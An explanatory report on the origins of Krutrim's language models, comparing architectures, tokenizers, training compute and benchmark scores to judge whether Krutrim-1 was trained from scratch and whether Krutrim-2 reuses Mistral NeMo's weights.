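# Krutrim's language models: built from scratch or adapted from other models?

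## What it means to build a language model from scratch or from another model

Krutrim is an artificial intelligence company founded by Bhavish Aggarwal, the Indian entrepreneur behind the ride-booking company Ola. In December 2023 it presented its first large language model, a program that generates text. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Ola Unveils ChatGPT Clone, Calls it Krutrim*, Aggarwal told the launch audience that the model was "not just a wrapper on some existing API" and was not someone else's model with a little extra training. The magazine doubted that a company could do such work in three months, and more people became doubtful when the chatbot named OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, as its creator. Krutrim-2 followed in early 2025, and Krutrim described it as "built on the Mistral-NeMo architecture", a design from the French company Mistral AI and the American chipmaker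 NVIDIA. By the company's own account, the two models have different origins, so whether Krutrim built its own model is a separate question for each.

### The parts of a model

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes an answer by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

The pieces are called tokens, and the tokenizer cuts text into them using a fixed vocabulary. Krutrim lists a vocabulary of 70,400 tokens for Krutrim-1. A common English word is usually a single token, but tokenizers made mainly for English break words in Indic languages, the languages of India, into many small fragments. *Indic LLM Suite* (Khan and Khapra, 2024) reports that this can take up to four times as many tokens for similar content. The model repeats its whole calculation for every token it writes, so a badly suited tokenizer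 makes answers slower and more expensive.

A model's architecture is its design, including the number of layers, their width, and the type of attention, the operation that lets the model use earlier words when processing later ones. Krutrim-1 first uses a table to turn each token into a list of 4,608 numbers. The list then passes through 32 layers, which each transform it by multiplying it by large grids of numbers. The architecture determines the number and size of the grids and the order in which the model uses them, but not the numbers they contain.

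Those numbers are the weights. They are set during training and store the model's knowledge and abilities. Krutrim-1 has about 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The architecture fits in a short settings file and some code. Copying a published architecture provides none of the trained model's knowledge, because the same design produces gibberish when its weights are random.

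A model's weights depend on its tokenizer in one place, the opening table, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. In Krutrim-1, this table has 70,400 rows of 4,608 numbers, or about 324 million weights. A developer who swaps the tokenizer of a finished model therefore has to replace or retrain the table.

### The stages of training

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. The developer starts with random weights and has the model predict each next token in a huge body of text. The error for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the error. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on Krutrim-1, reports pre-training the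 model on 2 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that makes 8.4 × 10²² operations, close to the 10²³ that Kallappa and colleagues give. The rule also implies that training a model of a given size on half as many tokens takes half the computation.

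In continued pre-training, the developer takes an already trained model and trains it further on new text, for example in Indic languages, using the same next-token prediction as training from scratch. The model may lose old abilities as it learns new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that uses chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers, to shape how an already trained model behaves. Kallappa and colleagues list translation, summarisation and coding among the tasks they taught this way, along with "Chat Bot Self-Identification", which teaches the chatbot what it is. They then used pairs of better and worse answers to adjust the weights so that the model favours the better ones, a method called direct preference optimization.

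A developer can run these later stages on its own base model or on someone else's, so fine-tuning or continued pre-training is not by itself evidence that a company started from another developer's model.

### From wrapper to new model

A developer has several options between paying for access to another company's model and designing a new one. These options differ mainly in whose architecture the developer uses and whose weights it starts from.

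| Case | Architecture | Weights at the start | What the developer trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Another company's | Another company's, usually on that company's servers | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning of another's model | Another's | Another's | Behaviour, on chosen examples |
| Continued pre-training of another's weights | Another's, sometimes with an extended tokenizer | Another's | Language and knowledge, on large amounts of new text |
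| Borrowed architecture, new weights | Another's | Random | Everything |
| New design, new weights | The developer's own | Random | Everything |

A wrapper is a product that passes users' questions to another company's model. Its maker pays to use the model but not to train it. The maker can add its own instructions to each question and filter the answers, but the other company holds the weights and can change the model, raise the price or cut off access.

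Fine-tuning usually starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and build on under its licence. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes two recent cases: Antares 1B, a small cybersecurity model that Cisco made from IBM's Granite 4.0 1B, and BTL-3, a coding add-on for the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B. BTL-3 uses a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin strips of new weights beside a large grid of old ones. At BTL-3's setting, a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 would get 327,680 new weights next to 26 million old ones, a little over 1%. Training so few weights is cheap, and the developer can run the result on its own machines. However, the developer can't control what the original maker put into pre-training, and it must keep to the licence.

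Continued pre-training changes a model more deeply. Khan and Khapra, who work on Indian-language AI at IIT Madras, describe it as the usual way to build Indic models when they wrote. Developers took an English model, typically Meta's Llama 2, added Indic tokens to its tokenizer and matching rows to its input embedding table, and continued its pre-training on Indic text. They then fine-tuned the result on translated English conversations to make a chatbot.

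Adapting an existing model can save a lot of computation, since training on 100 billion additional tokens takes a twentieth of the computation of training on 2 trillion. The other reason to adapt a model is the shortage of text in Indian languages. Khan and Khapra released what they call the largest pre-training corpus for these languages, and about 163 billion of its 251 billion tokens were produced by machine translation or transliteration. The developer gains a good deal of influence over which languages and facts the model handles well, but much of what the model has learned still comes from data that someone else chose. Khan and Khapra found that models adapted in this way wrote reasonably good Indic text but fell short on facts, because what a model has learned in English does not carry over well to other languages.

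A developer that borrows an architecture but trains new weights pays the full cost of pre-training, which depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens for about $5.6 million, compared with $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*. DeepSeek's figure works out to $2 for each of its 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), so it seems to cover little besides chip time. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* reports that pre-training the 2026 South Korean model on about 12 trillion tokens took 2 million GPU hours on newer chips. Training new weights lets the developer choose all the data and make its own tokenizer. Copying the architecture avoids the trial runs that a new design needs, and existing software can often run the model with little change.

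Designing a new architecture adds the cost of that research, and the result is rarely entirely new. Solar Open 2 has an unusual mix of layers, but Raschka identifies three out of every four as Kimi Delta Attention, a component whose name includes that of a Chinese model family. Nearly every language model today is a variant of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so whether an architecture is borrowed or new is a matter of degree.

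Not every model fits this order. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleges that Huawei made its Pangu Pro MoE by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which means reworking the weights of a finished model into a different architecture. Huawei rejected the allegation. If it were true, Pangu Pro MoE would combine a newer design with borrowed weights.

### What "from scratch", "foundation model" and "built on" cover

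Researchers who study the origins of models classify them by where their weights came from. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a derived model as one its developer obtained by further processing another model, as opposed to one "trained independently from scratch". By that definition, which this report uses, a developer who copies a published architecture and pre-trains it from random weights has built a model from scratch. Some people expect more from the phrase, including an original design, and part of the dispute over Indian models is about that expectation.

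"Foundation model" is a looser term for a general base that can serve many uses, and companies apply it to a model wherever its weights came from. NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* reports that Krutrim is developing a "multilingual Indic foundation model using Mistral NeMo 12B", while another Indian company, Zoho, will pretrain models "from scratch".

The phrase "built on the architecture of" causes the most confusion because it fits two different cases. Read literally, it means that a model has a borrowed architecture and new weights. Krutrim-1 is an example, according to the company's description. Its public files carry the tag "mpt", the label of a design that the American company MosaicML published in 2023, and Krutrim lists the base model as "Trained from scratch".

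Developers also describe a model as built on another model's architecture when they started from that model's weights. In Krutrim's own paper, Kallappa and colleagues describe Kannada LLaMA, Tamil LLaMA and similar models as "constructed upon the open source Llama2 architecture", although the developers of those models trained Llama 2 itself further. Krutrim writes that Krutrim-2 is "built on the Mistral-NeMo 12B architecture" and lists its base version as "Trained with MN12B architecture". This wording could mean either that Krutrim trained new weights or that it continued pre-training Mistral's.

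A developer can easily remove the doubt by naming the exact set of weights it started from. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025), a catalogue page for a model by the Indian company Sarvam AI, gives the architecture as Mistral-Small and, on a separate line, names Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503 as the model that Sarvam started from.

### Evidence about a model's origin

A chatbot's answer about who made it is weak evidence of whether it was built from another model. The 2026 test *who do llms self identify as* put short identity questions to 190 models, and about 60% of them gave a wrong name at least once, though only about 8% of all answers were wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found the problem in 7 of 27 models and, after comparing the models' outputs, attributed it to hallucination rather than reuse. Web text contains many of ChatGPT's answers,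 and a model can pick up the name along with the style. Neowin reported that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. If a model gives the same wrong name nearly every time, there is more reason to suspect reuse, but the likelier explanation may still be that it was trained on another model's answers, which doesn't involve that model's weights.

A correct answer about who made a model proves just as little. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that 220 prompts out of 940,000 were enough to train the model Tülu 3 to say that the American institute Ai2 had made it, and that the model also credited Ai2 with other companies' models.

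The developer's papers and model cards are better evidence because they commit the company to details that others can check, though the company still chooses what to include. Raw training records are harder to invent than a description. When a rival accused Upstage of deriving its earlier Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, Upstage held a public session in Seoul in January 2026 and showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), KoreaTechDesk reported.

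Anyone who can download a model can check its dimensions and vocabulary. If they differ from those of the suspected source, simple reuse of its weights is unlikely. A match shows a shared design and possibly a shared tokenizer, but doesn't establish where the weights came from. Shared code doesn't establish this either. Upstage took parts of its software for running Solar Open from an open-source codebase, which according to Digital Today is common practice under the licence.

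Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence of whether one model was built from another. Two models that start from different random weights end up with different weights even if they share an architecture, whereas a model trained further from an existing one usually still clearly resembles it. Chen, Shang and Liu compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) and could tell pairs with a common base from pairs with independent origins.

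Such a comparison needs the files of both models. When people can reach a chatbot only through a website, investigators have to work from its answers. Carefully built prompts reveal more about its origin than asking it for a name. Hu and colleagues tested their prompts on about 700 modified versions of five base models and matched most of them to the right base, with almost no false alarms.

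## Krutrim's first model, 2023 to early 2025: the claim, the doubts and the technical record

Aggarwal unveiled Krutrim's first model on 15 December 2023. *Ola Introduces Krutrim, India’s Own Multi-Lingual AI* (Bhandari, 2023) reports that a team in Bangalore and San Francisco trained it. Aggarwal said that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and beat GPT-4 in several Indic languages. He denied that it was a wrapper or the result of "a little bit of fine-tuning", and called it "foundational work starting from the science layer" that changed the mathematics and algorithms of language models to suit Indian languages. This last claim goes well beyond training from scratch, since a developer can pre-train new weights without changing the mathematics.

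Analytics India Magazine found the speed hard to believe. Sarvam AI and other Indian companies had taken longer than three months even though they built on Llama 2 or GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had needed four months to make its chatbot Grok. Aggarwal didn't disclose how many GPUs Krutrim had used or what data it had trained the model on, and the company released no research paper. *Ola CEO unveils AI model Krutrim, but details sketchy* (Das, 2023) also noted that the data source was missing. Outsiders couldn't yet test the model to check the claim.

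### The chatbot's answers about OpenAI

Krutrim opened its chatbot to the public in February 2024, shortly after investors had valued the company at $1 billion. Users soon posted screenshots in which the chatbot called itself GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, Benzinga reported. One user wrote that it had described itself as made from open-source weights. The two answers can't both be right, because OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3.5.

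Analytics India Magazine's *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Chatbot is High on Hallucinations* also describes the chatbot naming OpenAI as its creator. In the magazine's tests, the chatbot refused to discuss OpenAI or rival models such as Llama. The article reports that many people suspected the chatbot was a wrapper around OpenAI's GPT models because Krutrim had disclosed so little.

The chatbot made many other mistakes. *Everyone's asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI* (Bose, 2025) describes screenshots in which it said that the West Indies won the 1983 Cricket World Cup (India did) and that Hillary Clinton won a US presidential election in 2014. Critics treated such errors as further proof that the product was a sham, but if anything they count slightly against the wrapper theory, since GPT-3.5 would probably have got the cricket question right.

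Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI makes a chatbot for farmers, told Krutrim on X that if it had built the model from scratch, it could replace the mentions of OpenAI in its dataset with its own name, or use DPO. He almost certainly meant direct preference optimization, a method described in Krutrim's own paper that trains a model on better and worse answers, though Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola’s Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator* expands the abbreviation as "Differential Privacy Optimization". Krutrim thanked Desai and replied that it had "found the root cause to be a data leakage issue" in an open-source dataset it had used for fine-tuning. Presumably the dataset contained answers that named OpenAI as the chatbot's maker, and the model had learned to imitate them. Krutrim didn't name the dataset in its reply, so outsiders couldn't check its explanation.

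The same answer turned up again about a year later. TelecomLive's *Ola’s Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* reported the new complaints in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success had drawn attention to countries trying to catch up with the United States. Either Krutrim's correction was incomplete or the fine-tuning dataset was not the only source of the problem.

On its page about Krutrim-2, Krutrim then gave a different explanation for the first model's behaviour. It blamed "the prevalence of synthetic web data", meaning web text written by other AI models, and the small model's limited capacity for alignment, the training that shapes behaviour. It added that the model was prone to confirmation bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question assumes. Kallappa and colleagues had measured this tendency in an early fine-tuned version, which gave in to false or adversarial questions about 14% of the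 time. Bose gives an example in which the public chatbot answered a leading question about China by saying that China had beaten Australia to win the 1983 Cricket World Cup. The same tendency could have led the chatbot to say yes when a user asked whether OpenAI had made it.

The two explanations are compatible. The first concerns fine-tuning and the second mostly pre-training, and fine-tuning looks like the bigger cause. According to the model card, the training data ended in April 2023, only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's answers can't have made up much of the 2 trillion tokens. Such answers were much more common in the open fine-tuning datasets of 2023. Ibrahim recalls in *Building an LLM From Scratch for Indic Languages* that the Krutrim team put together its fine-tuning data partly by translating and adapting English datasets, which can easily introduce another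 chatbot's name.

### How a model trained from scratch can name another company

A model can pick up a false account of its origin without any use of the other company's weights:

1. The developer pre-trains the model from random weights. Nothing in the data identifies the developer as its maker. Krutrim-1's data ended eight months before Aggarwal presented the model, so it could hardly have included a description of it.
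2. The data does include conversations in which ChatGPT introduces itself. Suppose the model gives "OpenAI" a probability of 1% after the words "I was created by". The prediction error is then 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. At 90% the error is only 0.1.
3. Fine-tuning on answers copied from ChatGPT raises the probability further. A few hundred examples can be enough, as with the prompts that taught Tülu 3 to name Ai2.
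4. The developer adds examples with the correct name. These work well for questions that resemble the examples, and less well for unusual wordings, other languages or leading questions.
5. The chatbot picks its words partly at random. If "OpenAI" still has a probability of 2%, about 200 of every 10,000 users who ask will see it, and those are the users who post screenshots.

xAI had dealt with a similar case a week before Krutrim's launch. *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023) describes a screenshot by Jax Winterbourne, a security tester, in which Grok refused a request because it went against "OpenAI's use case policy". Some users asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's codebase, as The Hindu reported. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin answered that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that Grok's training had picked some up by accident. In the fuller version that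 the Daily Dot quotes, Babuschkin called the problem very rare and said that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

Many people didn't believe this, and at the time they had only xAI's word for it. In March 2024 xAI published the weights of Grok-1, which showed that it did have a large model of its own. Krutrim took about a year longer to publish its model's weights.

### What Krutrim published

Krutrim published the weights of its first model in early 2025. The model card lists the base version as "Trained from scratch" and dates the training to October and November 2023. It gives 31 January 2024 as the release date of both the base and fine-tuned versions but links only to the fine-tuned one. A timeline on Krutrim AI Labs' *India's Frontier AI Research Lab* puts the start of training in September 2023. The timeline may include trial runs, since Ibrahim describes test models with 125 million, 350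 million and 1 billion weights.

Kallappa and colleagues also report that the team trained the model on NVIDIA H100 chips. The team took some of the 2 trillion tokens from collections that others had already cleaned, such as a subset of RedPajama. It says that hundreds of billions of tokens were in Indic languages.

Some of the documentation came out earlier, in July 2024, when a second group of Krutrim staff described how the company collected its text and built its tokenizer (Kumar, Kakde and colleagues, 2024). They trained versions of the tokenizer with vocabularies of about 70,000, 85,000 and 100,000 tokens and had linguists remove gibberish and characters from other languages. The largest version averaged 1.80 tokens per word in Odia, a language of eastern India, compared with 6.39 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. The gap was much smaller in Hindi, at 1.39 against 1.62. Krutrim-1's vocabulary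 of 70,400 tokens is close to that of the smallest version.

A new tokenizer is moderately good evidence of a new model. Ibrahim, whom both papers list as a contributor, writes that the team considered adapting LLaMA, Falcon or MPT but decided against it because their tokenizers broke Indic words into too many pieces. A developer can give an existing model a new tokenizer by replacing its input embedding table and retraining it, so Ibrahim overstates the case in saying that a team that wants its own tokenizer has to pre-train from scratch. But replacing the table gives up some of the benefit of starting from an existing model.

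This record gives little support to Aggarwal's claim about new mathematics. Kallappa and colleagues say the architecture "draws from the standard decoder only transformer framework", the design behind most chatbots. They took its main refinements from published research, including ALiBi, which gives less weight to words further back, and grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several parts of the attention calculation share stored results. Krutrim's own contribution was mostly in the data and the tokenizer.

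### Whether two months was enough

Training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. An H100 can in theory do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 4 × 10¹⁴.

8.4 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 58,000 GPU-hours

That takes 19 days on 128 chips, or 38 days at half the speed, which still fits into October and November. At full speed, about 40 chips would have been enough if the run had used the whole two months. Krutrim hasn't given the number of chips in its paper or on the card, but a well-funded company could have obtained a cluster of 128 in 2023.

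The cost was manageable too. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its chips, 58,000 hours would have cost about $117,000. H100s were harder to get in 2023, but even at three times that price the run would have cost about $350,000. Analytics India Magazine reported that Krutrim had already raised $24 million in debt.

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and data preparation, and preparing the data may have been the slower part. Kumar and colleagues processed about 5.5 million web archive files, and extracting the text took 40 to 60 minutes per file. That is roughly 4.5 million hours of processing, which would take two months with about 3,100 files running at a time. They included web data from as late as December 2023, so some of the work must have come after Krutrim-1. The company rented machines from Amazon for this job, and renting several thousand processors is routine.

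The project's speed is therefore no evidence against Krutrim's claim. The magazine's comparison with slower Indian companies doesn't change this, because the time a company needs depends on its staff, data and money as well as on whether it starts from another model's weights.

### Comparison with MPT-7B and other open models

Alongside the "mpt" tag, the published files include `modeling_mpt.py` and `configuration_mpt.py`, so Krutrim used at least some of the code, as well as the architecture, that MosaicML had released with its open-weight model MPT-7B. The dimensions of Krutrim's model don't match those of MPT-7B, which suggests that Krutrim didn't use its weights too. They don't match those of other well-known open models of about this size from 2023 either.

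| Model | Width | Layers | Attention heads | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-1 | 4,608 | 32 | 48 | 70,400 |
| MPT-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 50,432 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Falcon-7B | 4,544 | 32 | 71 | 65,024 |

The width is the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and it determines the size of nearly every grid of weights. One of the attention grids in MPT-7B measures 4,096 by 4,096, and its counterpart in Krutrim-1 measures 4,608 by 4,608, so a developer can't load the first into the second. Krutrim-1 therefore can't have come from ordinary fine-tuning or continued pre-training of any of the other four models in the table.

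The file sizes confirm the dimensions on the card. The three weight files in Krutrim's repository total 14.7 gigabytes, or 7.35 billion weights at two bytes per weight. With the card's dimensions, each layer needs about 49.5 million weights for attention and another 170 million for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, if that part has MPT's usual proportions. Thirty-two such layers plus the opening table of 324 million weights also come to 7.35 billion.

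The model's dimensions can't show that its starting weights were random. Krutrim could have enlarged the grids of a smaller model and continued its training, much as Huawei allegedly reworked Qwen's weights, or it could have started from weights that a supplier never published. None of the sources reports a sign of either, and enlarging a model would have been a strange choice when a run from random weights cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Checkpoints from the first days of training would be much better evidence than the dimensions, because their inner layers would still resemble any model that Krutrim had started from.

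The published weights also settle part of the wrapper question, because they belong to a working model that anyone can run without OpenAI's servers. The only evidence that the website ran this same model in February 2024 is the company's own account, which nothing in the record contradicts.

### Who supplied the software and the chips

The training software probably came from MosaicML too. Besides the file names, the evidence is a plot of pre-training loss in the paper by Kallappa and colleagues. It is labelled "loss/train/total", the name used for that quantity in Composer, MosaicML's free training program. Ibrahim instead says that the team used NVIDIA's Megatron-LM for its large runs. Ibrahim also describes a different way of encoding word positions and a different activation function (the simple operation between grids) from those in the paper. The paper and the released files agree with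 each other, so they are the better guide to what Krutrim-1 contains. Ibrahim's account is more useful for the team's reasons than for technical details.

The paper doesn't name the owner of the H100s. The nearest thing to a supplier's statement came from Intel (2024), which announced in April 2024 that Krutrim was using its technology to pre-train and fine-tune "its first India foundational model" and was now pre-training a larger one on Intel's Gaudi 2 chips. This seems to conflict with the paper, which says the first model was trained on H100s. A Krutrim blog post offers a likely explanation. Engineers from both companies ran pre-training experiments with the existing model on both chips to compare performance for the price. The original run could therefore have been on H100s, and Intel's announcement could refer to the later work.

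### Differences between the published scores

Krutrim has published three different results for its first model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The score is 0.51 in the paper, 0.495 on the model card and 0.47 on the Krutrim-2 page. Gaps of this size are common, and the company may have tested different fine-tuned versions or set up the test differently. All three scores are close to the 0.472 that Krutrim measured for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, roughly as one would expect of a new model of that size trained on the same number of tokens.

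The results differ more on IndicSentiment, which tests whether a model can tell positive from negative text in Indian languages. Kallappa and colleagues report scores between 0.94 and 0.97 for Krutrim-1 in eight languages, while the Krutrim-2 page lists its average as 0.65 across eleven. They showed the model three worked examples before each question and the later test showed none, which may account for much of the gap.

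The paper also appears to contain a copying error. In all seven languages, it gives GPT-3.5 the same score for translation as for recognising paraphrases, although the two tests use different measures. Krutrim left GPT-3.5 out of both comparisons on the model card. The card repeats the paper's statement that Krutrim-1 beat Llama 2 on 10 of 16 English tasks, but the card's own figures show Krutrim-1 ahead on 9 and the same average for both models.

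## Krutrim-2, 2024 to 2026: how much comes from Mistral NeMo

NVIDIA mentioned Krutrim's second model before Krutrim released it. In *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers Using LLMs* (October 2024), Dhupar listed Krutrim among NVIDIA's Indian customers and wrote that it was developing an Indic model "using Mistral NeMo 12B". The post describes Mistral NeMo as a finished language model and uses "from scratch" only for other companies' models. The wording most naturally means that Krutrim was starting from Mistral NeMo's weights. But the post is marketing, and Dhupar may not have chosen the wording to distinguish adapted models from ones built from scratch.

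Krutrim-2 came out a few months later. *Krutrim 2 instruct* (2025), a page by Featherless, which hosts open models, dates the release to 2 February 2025. The model card gives 31 January 2024, but the year must be a mistake for 2025, because the same card dates the training to December 2024 and January 2025.

The Krutrim-2 card describes the base version as "Trained with MN12B architecture", while the Krutrim-1 card said "Trained from scratch". By then, people had doubted the origin of Krutrim's first model for a year, so the company would have had good reason to repeat that phrase if it had trained the second model from random weights. But the new wording is ambiguous, and other evidence is needed to show that the company reused Mistral NeMo's weights.

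### The published specifications

Most of the figures for Krutrim-2 come from its model card, and the inner width comes from Krutrim's GitHub page. The figures for Mistral NeMo come from Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407*, except the dates, which come from NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-12B-Base*.

| Feature | Krutrim-2 | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 | 40 |
| Width | 5,120 | 5,120 |
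| Attention heads | 32 | 32 |
| Size of each head | 128 | 128 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 8 |
| Inner width of the feed-forward part | 14,336 | 14,336 |
| Vocabulary | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Context window | 128K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Training data up to | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Training period | December 2024 to January 2025 | May to June 2024 |

Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention operation. In both models, every four heads share one set of stored keys and values, which makes eight key-value heads. In most models, the number of heads times the size of each head equals the width, but in these two it is 32 × 128 = 4,096, which is less than the width. Sharing this unusual feature suggests that Krutrim-2 follows Mistral's design very closely, as Krutrim acknowledges.

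The file sizes match the table. The ten weight files in Krutrim's repository total 49.0 gigabytes, or 12.25 billion weights at four bytes each. The single-file copy of Mistral AI's *Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407* is 24.5 gigabytes, which is the same number of weights at two bytes each.

The date at which the training data ends is more interesting than the architecture because it doesn't depend on the model's design. Krutrim trained its model at least six months after Mistral and NVIDIA trained theirs, yet both models' training data ends in April 2024. Krutrim may have inherited the date along with the weights, or copied it from NVIDIA's card. But the date could also come from FineWeb2, a large public collection of multilingual web text released in December 2024. Its data also ends in April 2024, and Krutrim's researchers used it in later work, so the shared date is only weak evidence of copying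 or reuse.

The length of the training period doesn't settle whether Krutrim trained the model from scratch either. By the same calculation as for Krutrim-1, pre-training 12.25 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would take about 102,000 hours on one H100, or two months on about 70 of them. Krutrim would probably have needed more text than that to come close to Mistral NeMo, since Llama 2 13B, a model of similar size, scored only about 0.55 on MMLU after 2 trillion tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens would have needed about 340 chips for two months, which is expensive but possible.

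### The tokenizer

Krutrim-1 had its own Indic tokenizer, but Krutrim-2 has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the same size as that of Mistral's tokenizer, Tekken. This match is better evidence of reused weights than the layer counts are, because changing a trained model's tokenizer erases part of what the model has learned.

For example, if token 50,000 in Mistral's vocabulary is "river", row 50,000 of the opening table becomes useless when a new tokenizer assigns that number to a Tamil syllable. Mistral NeMo has a second table of the same size at its output, which it uses to score possible next tokens. The two tables hold about 1.3 billion of the model's 12.25 billion weights. A developer who wants to keep all the trained weights has to keep the tokenizer, whereas one who starts from random weights can choose any tokenizer without losing trained weights.

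Krutrim had its own tokenizer, which it considered better. Its tokenizer page reports that this tokenizer needs fewer tokens for Indian languages than several others, including Mistral NeMo's. The comparison also includes DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, so Krutrim was promoting its own tokenizer at about the time it released Krutrim-2 with a different one. Four of the page's six authors also worked on Krutrim-2.

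Tekken is a particularly odd choice for a new Indian model. Shravan (2026) found in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* that it has no tokens for the Odia script, so it cuts every Odia character into three pieces and needs about 18 tokens for an average Odia word. But Shravan's tests also weaken the argument, because Krutrim-1's tokenizer averaged 5.27 tokens per word and Tekken 5.21, so by this measure Krutrim lost nothing by switching. Krutrim-1's average is hard to reconcile with the much lower figures that Krutrim's staff had published for trial versions of their tokenizer, such as 1.80 in Odia. Still, the argument depends on what Krutrim believed when it chose Tekken, and it believed that its own tokenizer was better.

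A developer who reuses a model's weights can still change its vocabulary. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes how a team kept an NVIDIA model's existing tokens and added 32,000 new ones for eight Indian languages, which reduced the average from 3.55 to 2.18 tokens per word. Krutrim-2's vocabulary is exactly the same size as Mistral NeMo's, so Krutrim evidently didn't expand it this way.

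The tokenizer files make it unlikely that the two models share a vocabulary size of 131,072 by coincidence, though that is possible because the number is 2¹⁷ and developers like powers of two. Krutrim-2's main tokenizer file is 17.1 megabytes, the same size as the copy of Mistral NeMo's tokenizer uploaded by Erland, in *mistral-nemo / tokenizer.json*. Mistral's official file is 9.26 megabytes, but newer versions of the usual software save the same tokenizer in a longer form. Krutrim-2's tokenizer settings file is 178 kilobytes, the same as in the copy by Xenova, in *Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-Tokenizer*. Matching sizes don't prove that the contents match, but anyone could check by comparing the two vocabularies entry by entry, which takes a few minutes.

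### What Krutrim's staff have written

Unlike Sarvam AI with Sarvam-M, Krutrim has not named any weights it started from, and it has not said that it started from random ones. On its release page, Krutrim writes that the model "is pre-trained on high quality data" in several stages, each with a different data mix, context length and batch size. This could describe training from scratch, but the team that adapted the NVIDIA model also trained in stages, using about 1.27 trillion tokens, first of broad data, then of high-quality data and finally of long texts.

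*BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Krutrim researchers, comes closest to an answer. Six of its eleven authors had also worked on Krutrim-2. The paper lists a few Indian models trained from scratch, including Krutrim's first model but not its second. The omission may mean little, since each entry cites a paper and Krutrim-2 has only a code repository and web pages.

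The paper is more useful for showing how these researchers use the word "architecture". They describe two experiments with "a 1B parameter LLaMA-3.2 architecture". In one they continued training Meta's weights on 50 billion tokens, and in the other they trained from scratch on 15 billion tokens of Indic web text. Since they use the same phrase for both, they could well have written "built on the Mistral-NeMo 12B architecture" about a model that began with Mistral's weights.

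Krutrim has documented that it reused Mistral NeMo's architecture. That it also reused the weights is an inference, but a strong one. The weights were free to download and fitted Krutrim's chosen design exactly, and Krutrim gave up a tokenizer it was proud of to use a vocabulary of the matching size. Starting from random weights after that would have forgone months of existing training for no visible benefit.

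### How the scores differ from Mistral NeMo's

If Krutrim-2 did start from Mistral's weights, the difference between the two models' scores is roughly what Krutrim's own training added. This table gives a selection of the results on the card. Krutrim ran the tests itself on all three models.

| Test | Krutrim-1 | Mistral NeMo Instruct | Krutrim-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicSentiment (positive or negative text) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
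| IndicCOPA (cause and effect) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| IndicXNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Flores, English to Indic languages (translation) | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K, no examples shown (school mathematics) | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

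The gains in Indian languages are large, except on IndicXNLI, where there is almost no improvement. In translation from English, Krutrim-2 matches the 0.48 that Krutrim lists for GPT-4o and slightly exceeds the 0.46 for Llama 3.3 70B, a model nearly six times its size.

Krutrim-2 is worse than Mistral NeMo at general knowledge. This would be expected if it was adapted from NeMo and forgot some of its old knowledge while learning Indian languages, but also if it was a separate model trained on less text, so the scores can't show where its weights came from. The MMLU score Krutrim reports for Mistral NeMo agrees with the 68.0% on Mistral's model card, which is some reason to trust the English results.

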